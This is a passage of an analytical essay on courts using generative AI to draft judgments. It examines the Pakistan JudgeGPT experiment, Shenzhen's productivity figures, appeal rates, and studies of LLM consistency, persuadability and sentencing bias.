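The Superior Court had recently been more permissive. In October 2025 it approved a pilot in which about 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for decision-making (Millán, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, 2025). Twenty-two volunteers took part between December and March (Superior Court of Québec, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). Five months later its chief justice signed guidelines that keep draft judgments away from AI. The court may have changed its mind,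 or it may see a controlled trial as different from judges choosing their own commercial tools. The guidelines are consistent with the second explanation, because they provide for periodic review and acknowledge that specialised court tools have potential.

### Draft rules in India and a suspended system in Taiwan

India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on judicial AI on 3 June 2026 and invited comments. The draft seeks to prohibit the use of AI to reach decisions, according to Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*. Such a ban rules out a system that proposes who should win, but on its own it does not stop a judge who has already decided from asking a model to write her reasons. To prevent this, opponents of AI drafting need a rule that expressly mentions reasons, as Quebec's does.

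On 27 August 2023, Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, announced a generative AI system for drafting criminal judgments. It hoped to lighten judges' workloads and promised that judges would still decide the core of each case. A month later, the Judicial Reform Foundation, a campaign group, held a press conference on what it called three doubts and three risks of AI-drafted judgments. The Judicial Yuan responded the next day. By 6 October, it was preparing guidelines and reconsidering when to launch the system.

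It later suspended the system, according to Ying-Ting Liu's Taipei master's thesis, *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents* (2026). The promise that judges would keep the core of the decision, which is also central to China's assistive principle, had not been enough to get the system into use.

Liu proposes that whether courts may use generative AI should depend on the type of document and how close the work is to the core of judging. AI would have no part in a judgment's findings of fact or its application of the law. Courts could use it for routine enforcement papers, which follow a fixed format, if a person confirmed each one. Under this proposal, the judge would have to write her own reasons for disbelieving the neighbour, but a model could prepare the paperwork for collecting the money if Mr Li still didn't pay.

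## Whether AI drafting saves time without lowering quality

The best evidence on whether AI saves judges time comes from Pakistan, where researchers used a lottery to decide which trial judges got an AI assistant and when. Courts in Shenzhen make the most striking claim, that each judge closed about 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024. But neither source compares how long a judge takes to check a draft properly with how long she takes to write the reasons herself, and the argument that AI drafting saves time depends most on that comparison.

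### The Pakistan experiment

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, while the European Union has 22. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested whether AI could help Pakistan's judges get through more cases in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the judges, to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, JudgeGPT retrieves ten passages from 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes and gives them to the model. The answer cites the passages in footnotes, which the judge can open to check the source.

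The 1,559 trial judges who enrolled made up about half of the country's total. A lottery put them into three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Average logins | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | about 56 | about 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Law and technology | about 10 | about 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Law and technology | 0 | 0 |

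Both courses consisted of six lectures with homework, and the best students could win a trip to a symposium in Zurich. The control group also took a course, so Mehmood and colleagues could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of taking a course. The targeted course taught judges to search, summarise and draft with JudgeGPT, and to check its citations. Judges who got the tool without this course barely used it.

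The groups differ so much in size because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to get the full package. It trained these judges in three waves, with 487 starting in March 2024, 492 in September and 218 in February 2025, when the two smaller groups also started.

### The extra cases

Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated each district's exposure, which is the number of judges from the March 2024 wave divided by the number of judges sitting there in 2023. They then compared how the number of closed cases changed in 2024 in districts with more and less exposure. Their main estimate is:

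extra cases closed in 2024 = 9,239 × exposure

In the median district, exposure was about 20%, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200 a year. The judges did not report working longer hours. They had spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes per case, and their weekly hours on these tasks hardly changed. If they did close more cases, they spent less time on each.

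The size of the effect is hard to believe. In an average district of 20 judges, the estimate implies 462 extra closed cases a year for each judge with the tool, an increase of about a third. But judges who took the targeted course sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks. That would mean about two extra closed cases for every prompt, and some of the prompts were probably homework. A judge might reuse one good order in dozens of uncontested cases, or pick up habits on the course that save time without the tool, but the effect is still very large for about five prompts a week.

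Judges also used JudgeGPT less over time. In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of the 1,531 registered users did. Some may have moved to commercial chatbots, since GPT-4 models are now old. But judges would be reluctant to give up a tool that let them do a third more work in the same hours, so the decline is some reason to doubt that JudgeGPT saved that much time.

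One reason to doubt the estimate is that the lottery decided which enrolled judges went first, but not how many judges enrolled in each district. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. Twelve enrol in one and three in the other, and the lottery puts a third of each group in the first wave. Exposure is then 20% in one district and 5% in the other, almost entirely because of enrolment. If the district with more enrolled judges also had a new court president who was determined to clear the backlog that year, it would have closed more cases even without AI.

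Mehmood and colleagues control for lasting differences between districts and for the number of judges and vacancies, and they find that districts with high and low exposure looked similar beforehand. These checks account for districts that were always efficient, but not for districts that became efficient in 2024. A better test would compare districts where the same share of judges enrolled but the lottery picked more of them in some than in others. The researchers also reshuffled the treatment at random 1,000 times, and the reshuffled data rarely produced an estimate as large as the real one. They don't specify whether they reshuffled it among the enrolled judges, which would largely answer the concern about 2024, or swapped exposure figures between districts, which would not.

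Something other than JudgeGPT clearly affected Pakistan's courts in 2024, because the number of cases they closed rose from 3.3 million to 4.96 million. Even if each of the 487 judges in the first wave closed 462 extra cases, that would account for less than a seventh of the rise. Closed criminal cases rose by 82% and civil cases by only 15%, and the estimated effect of the tool was also larger for criminal cases. A drive to clear criminal cases could be mistaken for an effect of AI if it was strongest in the districts where many judges had enrolled.

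The exposure figure also has two problems. It leaves out the judges in the September wave, who had the tool by the end of 2024, so the estimate may include their extra cases in the first wave's effect. The researchers' summary statistics give exposure an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, which is impossible for a share of judges. If those values went into the main estimate, a handful of districts could have dominated it. The effect stayed positive whichever region the researchers left out. It was also positive, but less certain, when they reduced the influence of extreme values by using the logarithm of the number of treated judges. The evidence that exposure went with more closed cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that the increase was 6.3%.

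The case counts also cannot show that training made the difference, because both comparison groups took their courses after 2024. The conclusion that it did is based on how much judges used the tool. The researchers' preregistered plan mentions faster disposal of cases as an aim but does not list case counts among the primary outcomes.

JudgeGPT was cheap enough that a much smaller effect would have been worthwhile. It cost about $6 a month to run for each active user, while a Pakistani judge earns about $12,300 a year, so a gain of less than 1% in a judge's output would cover the running costs. Mehmood and colleagues estimate savings of $38.50 for every dollar spent, but their estimate assumes that courts would employ fewer judges, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the tool. For a court considering a similar tool, the savings matter less than whether the judgments got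 worse.

### How the researchers scored quality

Pakistan does not systematically digitise its lower courts' judgments, so the judges handed in their own opinions from before and after the course as coursework. The main comparison of quality covers 259 judges. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, one earlier and one later, with no indication of which was which. It scored each pair from −2 to +2, depending on which opinion was better and by how much, on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality.

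In the control group, the model rated the later opinion better in 42% of comparisons. With JudgeGPT and targeted training, it did so in about 59%. Comparing each judge with herself is sensible, because a judge who has always written well doesn't raise the result. The control group's figure may be below half because of ties, or because those judges wrote weaker opinions the second time. If they did, part of the 17-point gap comes from their decline. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 34 points, so the tool may not have improved the opinions at all.

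To find out whether the model was a reasonable judge of quality, the researchers gave 90 of the pairs to two experienced Pakistani lawyers. The lawyers worked separately and did not know who had written the opinions or which came first. Leaving out ties, where guessing would produce 50% agreement, the results were:

| Comparison | Agreed on the better opinion |
|---|---|
| One lawyer and the other | 73.0% |
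| The lawyers and GPT | 70.6% |
| GPT and the lawyers, where both lawyers agreed | 75.9% |
| GPT and Google's Gemini | 70.0% |

GPT was thus almost as good at predicting a lawyer's preference as another lawyer was, but this is a modest standard because the lawyers disagreed about more than a quarter of the pairs. The comparison also tests the scorer, not JudgeGPT. A GPT model may give higher scores to prose that another GPT model has polished. It would be stronger evidence if the lawyers preferred the later opinions of judges who had used JudgeGPT, but the researchers do not report whether they did.

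Neither the model nor the lawyers compared the opinions with the case files. In the loan case, a judgment that leaves out the neighbour could easily read better than one in which the judge struggles with her evidence, because it would be shorter and clearer and its reasons would fit its result. A reader with only the two texts could prefer it without knowing that anything was missing. The scores therefore measure how good a judgment seems from its text alone, which matters but is also what language models are best at improving.

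The other measures of the text show no clear change. Length and readability stayed about the same. References to statutes and precedents fell by an estimated three per opinion, compared with an average of about seven in the control group, but this estimate is very imprecise. The researchers see little evidence in these results that quality fell, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial decline. They also found no effect on bias about women or religion in the opinions' language.

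More than half of the judges in the control group told the researchers that they often used generative AI. AI-detection software flagged 15% of the text in the control group's opinions, compared with about 24% for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training. The study therefore compares opinions by judges who used more AI with opinions by judges who used less.

### What the judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the judges' prompts by purpose. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information about the law, such as whether a plaintiff has to appear in person to file a family suit. In about a fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to carry out something they had already decided, such as correcting an order's grammar or writing an order for an acquittal. This group includes both polishing and judge-first drafting.

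In another fifth of the prompts, judges handed over part of the judging. They supplied the facts and asked the tool to say who should win, give reasons, or write a whole judgment. One judge described two brothers fighting over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" This is close to having AI write the first draft, and judges did it even though Pakistan's Supreme Court had cautioned them to keep human oversight and verify the tool's references. The prompts alone don't show whether the judges accepted the answers uncritically.

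The JudgeGPT experiment tested a general assistant rather than AI drafting. Only about 15% of the average judge's conversations involved writing new text, and another 17% involved improving text the judge had already written. If JudgeGPT did help judges close more cases, quicker legal research may have contributed more than drafting did. A court could cite these results to support using AI only for research as easily as to support having it write the court's reasons.

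The course changed how judges used the tool. Compared with judges who had access but only generic training, those with targeted training asked for more help with improving and summarising text. They also asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which their teachers had warned were especially likely to lead a model to invent things. The course also seems to have led judges to decide first and then give the tool a specific task. This is encouraging for supporters of judge-first drafting, because it suggests that courts can teach the habit as well as write rules about it.

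### Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge

Shenzhen's system does draft reasons, so reliable figures from its courts would be more useful here than Pakistan's. Zheng reports 744 cases per judge for 2025, up 249 from 2024, which implies a 50.3% increase from 495.

Courts across China also closed more cases that year, up 8.9% according to the top court's work report. If output per judge in Shenzhen had grown at that rate, each judge would have closed about 539 cases, some 205 fewer than the actual figure. The comparison is rough because the national figure is for total cases, not cases per judge.

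Faster drafting could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Suppose a Shenzhen judge works 2,000 hours a year. At 495 cases, she spends about four hours on each. If every case needs one document, the courts' figures imply a saving of about 55 minutes per case. She could close about 640 cases a year if she didn't check the drafts at all, but only about 550 if she spent half an hour checking each one. To reach 744 in the same hours, she would need to save about an hour and 20 minutes per case. The system's file summaries and hearing questions could provide some of the remaining saving.

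Part of the increase could come from the mix of cases. A judge can close several undisputed credit card claims in the time that one company dispute takes. Nationally, bank card disputes rose by 17.7% in 2025 and loan disputes by 14.3%. Enforcement cases, in which a court makes someone comply with an existing judgment, rose by 15.6%, and judges need to write little new reasoning for them. If such cases grew even faster in Shenzhen, output per judge would have risen even without AI. Liu found that judges who handle small loan claims had little interest in the system, so AI drafting would probably explain little of a rise that came mainly from those claims.

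A change in the number of judges also affects how many cases each one closes. From July to September 2024, the first three months after the system's launch, Shenzhen's civil and commercial judges closed 49 cases a month each, 48.5% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. But the total number of these cases closed rose by only 31%. Both figures can be right only if the courts divided the cases among about 12% fewer judges. Judges may have retired or moved to other work, or the courts may have changed whom they count. If assistants took over some of the work, each remaining judge would look more productive.

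It is also odd that output rose so much so quickly, given that Liu told 第一财经 that many Shenzhen judges resisted the system at first because learning a new way of working took a lot of effort. Most changed their minds after they tried it and found that it made them more efficient. Their experience is a better reason than the early figures to think that the system saves some time, though busy people can misjudge how long they spend on things.

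A change in how courts count cases could also have inflated the increase. Until 2025, Chinese courts often sent disputes to mediation before registering them, so those that settled there never became court cases. Courts now register disputes first. The top court leaves successfully mediated disputes out of its figures for both years to keep the comparison fair. If Shenzhen counted them in 2025 but not in 2024, some of its extra cases are disputes that mediators settled. Mediation can also reduce the number of cases judges finish, because when mediators take the easy disputes, judges are left with harder ones that take longer.

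The starting caseload per judge looks less certain because an older report gives a higher figure. In 2024 Xinhua reported that Shenzhen's 1,173 judges handled over 700,000 cases a year. That is nearly 600 each, about 100 more than the 495 implied for that year.

| Cases per judge | Period | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 2025 | 744 | Zheng |
| Shenzhen | 2024 | 495 | Calculated from Zheng |
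| Shenzhen, "nearly 600" | A year, in a 2024 report | about 597 | Calculated from Xinhua |
| Guangdong province | 2025 | 483 | Calculated from Zheng |
| China | 2024 | 354 | AsiaNews |

Most likely, the 600 includes every case on the courts' books, while the 495 includes only those they finished. About 120,000 cases would then have been waiting at the end of the year, which is plausible for a busy city. If the 600 instead covers cases finished in an earlier year, 2024 was a bad year for Shenzhen, and its judges' output in 2025 was only about 25% above the earlier level.

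In 2024, when the system was running for only half the year, Shenzhen's judges already handled 40% more cases than the average Chinese judge. AsiaNews concludes that they handle about twice as many, but it compares Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge with a national average of 354 from a different year.

Averages can also hide who benefits. A court vice-president told Liu he worried that AI would make "the strong stronger", because judges who are good with the software would decide cases faster while others fell behind. Shenzhen could check this by using its logs to compare each judge's speed on the same type of case before and after she started using the system. The 23% saving reported for Shanghai at least measures time. For the national extension, the top court could get better evidence by choosing by lottery which courts get the drafting functions first, then publishing the results for each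 court.

### Appeal rates as a measure of quality

A court that speeds up may be getting more cases wrong, and people who lose unfairly can appeal. Mehmood and colleagues therefore checked whether appeals rose as courts closed more cases. The average was 19.4 appeals per 1,000 closed cases. At median exposure, the rate was lower by less than 1% of that average, and the evidence for this small fall is weak.

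This result is some evidence against the worry that judges simply closed more easy cases. If the extra 6.3% had been cases nobody would contest, the appeal rate should have fallen by more than one per 1,000. It fell by less than a fifth of that, so the extra cases seem to have led to appeals at close to the usual rate. But the figures include only appeals to other judges within the district courts. Appeals to the High Courts can take years, and the researchers do not yet know how many of the judgments a higher court will reverse.

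Even a longer follow-up would miss many errors, because people decide whether to appeal for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the judgment. If an AI-drafted judgment orders Mr Li to pay Ms Chen 9,000 yuan in costs when 5,000 would have been right, he may decide that the extra 4,000 yuan is not worth another hearing. He may also appeal against a sound judgment to get more time to pay.

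AI drafting can affect the appeal rate without changing the quality of decisions. A losing party may accept a clear, confident explanation even if it leaves out the evidence that should have won them the case. Fewer appeals could therefore mean that the reasons had become better or only more persuasive. This is a serious weakness in using the appeal rate to measure the quality of AI-drafted judgments, because AI is so good at producing persuasive text.

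Appeal rates also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In China the national rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2025, when the pilot of Shenzhen's drafting functions had reached at most a small fraction of courts. The top court presents the fall as a sign that trials are getting better. It also reports that regions which had used its shared case-handling platform for more than six months had lower appeal rates than the national average. Without those regions' rates from before they joined, nobody can tell whether the platform made a difference. If court managers treat a low appeal rate as a mark of good work, judges also have a reason to press the parties to settle, which lowers the rate whether or not the settlement is fair.

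Counting reversals would be better than counting appeals, but it would still miss bad reasons that lead to a defensible result. The South African school ruling that cited an invented case, for example, would count as a success because the appeal judges upheld the order.

A more reliable check would be to give independent lawyers a random sample of judgments, including those nobody appealed, along with the case files. The lawyers would look for missing evidence, wrong articles of law and reasons that do not support the result, without knowing which judgments AI had helped to write. Reviewing 500 judgments at two hours each would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one lawyer.

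## Whether AI drafts make like cases come out alike

AI can make judges' decisions more alike without making them right. To find out whether its software has made judgments fairer, a court has to check whether the software gives the same answer twice, whether judges who use it agree with one another more than before, and whether the results they agree on are right. Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others. If a program awarded every lender the full sum claimed, it would be consistent and the judges who signed its drafts would all agree, but a borrower such as Mr Li would have to pay again whatever he had already repaid.

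Most of the research tests models that choose an outcome themselves, so it applies more to draft-first drafting, sentence recommendations and predicted outcomes than to judge-first drafting.

### The same question asked twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compare language models to a judge whom the Supreme Court of Virginia removed after he settled a hard custody case by tossing a coin. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, changed the names, and summarised the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked each of three models every question 20 times, with the randomness setting at zero.

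A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was unstable on 28% of a smaller set of 50 questions, though its randomness could not be turned off.

This is a strict test on hard cases, and an undisputed credit card claim would produce far less variation. But a lawyer who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had given the same considerations different weight. A judge who checked every line of either answer as a draft could find nothing to correct.

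Newer models are more consistent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested models on 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Without any arguments from the parties, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 95% to 97% of trials, depending on how much reasoning it did first, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 89% to 93%. That still leaves 3% to 11% of answers going the other way. These figures count answers rather than questions, so they are not directly comparable with the older ones.

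A court could hide this variation by generating only one draft, but Mr Li's result would still depend on which draft the AI happened to produce.

### Changes that should make no difference

Two real cases are never identical, even when the law should treat them alike. One party may have a better lawyer, or the papers may reach the system in a different order. A consistent model must therefore give the same answer when details like these change, as well as when it is given the same case again.

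The order in which a model receives the case material affects its decisions more than it should. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases and found that both rated a defendant's guilt differently depending on whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2, but instructions to reason carefully did not reliably remove it. Polish legal professionals and lay people had also shown order effects on the same cases.

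A court could require every file to list the claimant's papers first. The AI's answers would then vary less, but claimants would always get any advantage that comes from going first, and a test that only repeated the question would no longer reveal that advantage.

Suttle and Lillis mainly wanted to know how far better advocacy sways a model. Four models acted as lawyers and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Then 20 judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) decided 24,000 trials. The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so each should have won half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. Their measure for a pair of advocates is:

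persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75% of the trials, the result is 0.25. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of trials, averaged over all pairings. The table shows the most uneven pairing for six of the judges.

| Model acting as judge (Suttle and Lillis) | Stronger advocate wins | Winner changes when order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
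| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 87% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano looks hardest to sway, but its answer changed more than half the time when the order changed. It probably could not tell a good argument from a bad one. Courts can run open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines to keep files confidential, but these two were more easily swayed than the leading closed models. Courts may therefore have to accept less consistency in exchange for confidentiality.

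A better argument sometimes deserves to win, because it points out something the judge would have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of real lawyers' arguments in the case. Those advocates did slightly better against copies of themselves without the summary, so the legal content made a small difference. The experiment covers only appeals on which real judges had split. Suttle (2026) acknowledges in *Judge Dread?* that nobody has run it on human judges, so models may be no worse than the people they assist.

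Still, the result matters for consistency even if the AI never proposes an outcome. In *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing research and case analysis shapes people's decisions. If Mr Li argues his own case and a borrower in the next courtroom has a good lawyer, the two may get different summaries and lists of issues even if their disputes are the same.

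The judge can also sway a model. In another test, Suttle and Lillis gave each model an argument against its first answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% to 18% of trials when given only the argument, but in 55% to 66% when also given its earlier answer, as in a conversation. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in at most 11% of trials in the conversational version. If a model changes its answer as readily as Claude did there, two judges with opposite hunches about the scooter could each argue with it and get it to agree.

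### Models and human judges on the same cases

Human judges also vary, and on some measures they vary more than models do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant, whose attitude had no bearing on the legal question, either regretted the violence or had publicly mocked the tribunal.

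GPT-4o decided each version of the case 25 times. It followed the precedent more closely than the judges did, and the defendant's attitude did not affect its decisions as it did theirs. When the precedent supported the remorseful defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only 40% of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges also gave a decision that contradicted their own explanation, which GPT-4o never did. However, the judges had only an hour, and their decisions did not affect a real defendant.

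Posner and Saran compare variation among people with random variation within one model. Running GPT-4o 100 times is closer to asking one person the same question 100 times than to asking 100 judges. If GPT-4o had misread the precedent, it could have made the same mistake in every run.

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car accident case that other researchers had given to 61 federal judges. The injured woman's losses came to 750,000 dollars. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law then capped the award at 250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. In the versions set in a Wyoming court, a firm rule pointed to the state where the accident happened, while in those set in South Dakota, a looser standard pointed to the state where both people lived.

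| Who decided (Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism*) | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the two people lived, which was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. It was as consistent as GPT-5, which made no errors in 200 runs, but it was wrong half the time, so a test of consistency alone would not have revealed its errors.

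The judges favored the law without the cap, even though their 52% is close to what random choice would produce. They chose it 69% of the time, when following the law would have meant choosing it 54% of the time. They may have been reluctant to cut the compensation of a badly injured woman. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer. If it allows more than one, some of the "errors" were a legitimate use of discretion. A model that always picks the same answer under an open standard makes results more uniform by removing discretion that judges may have been meant to have.

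*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers interpret this closeness as a sign of greater accuracy, though they treat the average as a minimal standard because nobody knows the correct sentence.

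That standard is easier to beat than it sounds. Suppose three judges give sentences of 16, 24 and 32 months in the same case. The average is 24 months, and the judges' sentences differ from it by an average of 5.3 months. A program that always answers 28 months is only four months off, so it counts as more "accurate" than the judges even though it adds four months to every sentence. The study is good evidence that models vary less than judges, but weaker evidence that the models' sentences are better.

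### Sentencing recommendations in Shanghai

Judges working with AI may behave differently from judges or AI alone. The most useful figures from real cases concern Shanghai's 206 system, which finds similar cases and predicts sentences. *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, in which Wu and Lin summarize their research, uses data from the city's prosecutors. Cases that prosecutors handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. The share that judges rejected was therefore about three tenths lower with AI (24.2% compared with 34.4%).

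Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases. If prosecutors used the system for routine thefts and worked out unusual frauds by hand, the AI cases would have been quicker and less controversial anyway. Wu and Lin do not explain in their summary how cases ended up in each group.

Even if the system did cause the rise in acceptance, it could have done so in two ways. It may have improved the recommendations. A prosecutor who knows only her own cases may ask for 36 months where the local judges usually give 24. After seeing a hundred similar cases, she asks for 25, and a judge working independently agrees. Alternatively, the prosecutor and the judge may both have followed the system. The prosecutor sees 27 months in the system, so she recommends 27. The judge, who can consult the same system, also sees 27 and takes it as confirmation. Acceptance would then rise even if 27 was wrong.

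Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives some support to the less flattering explanation. Once prosecutors had seen the system's number, they found it very hard to depart from, even when the details of the case might have justified it. They sometimes gave it more authority than it deserved. The system also offered a way to avoid blame, since officials who followed it, unlike those who departed from it, could point to the algorithm or its developer if the sentence turned out to be wrong.

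Defendants can also be shown the system's predicted sentence. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant pleads guilty in return for leniency. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might show the defendant a prediction of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end if he admits the offence now. The defendant, whose lawyer has no access to the system, may agree to three years. The prosecutor then recommends that sentence and the judge accepts it. The defendant, prosecutor and judge appear to have independently found the sentence reasonable, but all three started from the same prediction.

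Wu and Lin suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If judges also recorded that opinion, researchers could tell whether final sentences moved closer to the AI's recommendations because the recommendations had improved or because judges were just following them. Better recommendations would be closer to the judges' initial opinions too, whereas if judges were just following the AI, only their final sentences would move closer. Without such records, it is hard to separate the system's effect on consistency from its effect on prosecutors' and judges' habits. Wu and Lin also list the accuracy of the system's output among its unsolved problems.

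### A smaller gap around the wrong sentence

An invented example shows how a system can make sentences both more alike and less just. Suppose that the right sentence for a certain theft is 24 months. One court gives an average of 20 months and another gives 28, and each hears half the cases. Both then adopt a system whose draft says 27 months, and their judges move 70% of the way from their old sentence to the draft:

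new sentence = 0.3 × old sentence + 0.7 × draft

The lenient court now gives 24.9 months and the harsh one 27.3. The gap between them has fallen from eight months to 2.4, but the overall average has risen from 24 months to 26.1.

| Draft says | Lenient court | Harsh court | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 20.0 | 28.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| 24 months | 22.8 | 25.2 | 2.4 | 24.0 |
| 27 months | 24.9 | 27.3 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
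| 36 months | 31.2 | 33.6 | 2.4 | 32.4 |

The gap shrinks to 2.4 months whatever sentence the draft proposes, because it depends only on how far judges move toward the draft. A badly wrong draft would therefore narrow the gap as much as a perfect one if judges followed both equally. A court that measures the gap learns how much the system influences judges, but not whether the sentences it proposes are right.

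Despite its harm, the 27-month draft reduces the average error. Every sentence was four months too long or too short before the system arrived, and the average error is now 2.1 months. When judges move 70% of the way toward the draft, the average error falls as long as the draft is less than about 5.7 months off. A mediocre draft can therefore make sentences more accurate in courts where judges disagree widely.

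Who bears the errors also changes. Among 1,000 defendants, 500 used to serve four months too many, a total of 2,000 extra months. Now all 1,000 serve too long, a total of 2,100 extra months. The harsh court's defendants are slightly better off, while the lenient court's defendants go from four months too few to almost one too many. Whether this is progress depends on how a society weighs unequal punishment against excessive punishment, and people can't make an informed choice about that if the court publishes only the gap.

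### Bias from past judgments

In that example everyone knew the right sentence, but a real system learns from past sentences, including unfair ones. To test models for unfairness, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where the law makes the detail relevant, as it does with a defendant's job in a bribery case. They then asked 16 models to sentence the defendants in the resulting 177,100 sets of facts.

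With randomness at its lowest setting, changing a detail altered the answer in about one in six cases (the researchers give both 15% and 18%). Some of this may be the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, where the answer changes even though the question stays the same. Hu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the changes consistently went in one direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, so chance alone would produce about ten apparent biases per model. Fourteen of the 15 models in this part of the study had more than chance could plausibly explain.

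The biases often matched those that earlier research had found in real courts. Women generally received shorter sentences when the defendant's sex made a difference, and people registered in the countryside tended to receive longer ones when household registration did. The models that predicted real sentences more accurately were also more biased. This is a problem for any court that judges a system by how well it predicts past decisions, because the system could only score perfectly by copying the courts' prejudices too.

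These models' sentences were off by more than five years on average, so the study is a poor guide to how large the bias would be in a system that a court might adopt. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, and none could look up similar cases. Better models can come much closer to real sentences. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study on real criminal cases, reports sentences about as severe as the courts' own, with close agreement between runs and between models. But a model that matches the courts' sentences will still be biased if the courts were, and Hu and colleagues found that neither newer nor larger models were fairer.

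Models can also pick up biases from outside the courts. Chinese judgments seldom mention sexual orientation, yet Hu and colleagues found that it could affect the sentences a model gives defendants. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, which covers six models and 3,236 answers, heterosexual defendants received longer recommended sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. Changing the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it. Cleaning up the court records used for training would not be enough to prevent such a bias.

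Comparing courts will not reveal a bias they share. If every court gives rural defendants two extra months, the courts' averages match and the system looks consistent. But a rural thief and an urban thief who did the same thing get different sentences in every court, though their cases are alike. A deviation warning could flag a judge who doesn't add the two months.

### One shared system or many local ones

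Results from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that using a second model is a weak way for a court to catch the first model's errors. GPT-4o's answers matched the real court's 54% of the time, and Claude 3.5's matched 53% of the time. If the two models' disagreements with the court had been unrelated, their answers would have matched each other about half the time, but they matched 79% of the time.

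The two models therefore often departed from the court in the same direction. The summaries may have biased both models in the same way, or the models may have learned similar tendencies from similar training texts. Since judges had split on all of these cases, the court was not necessarily right either. But agreement between two models gives a judge much less independent support than agreement between two colleagues who reached the same view separately.

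Using the same system everywhere makes shared errors worse, but using different systems can undo the gain in consistency. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes how courts and prosecutors across China began building their own platforms. The high court of Hainan province has its own system for drafting judgments, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

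Suppose the two courts in the theft example each buy a system trained on local judgments, and the draft sentence is 22 months in the lenient court and 32 in the harsh one. If judges again move 70% of the way towards the draft, the final sentences become 21.4 and 30.8 months. The gap between the courts has grown from eight months to 9.4, although judges within each court now agree more closely. This gap grows whenever the courts' drafts are further apart than their old sentences were.

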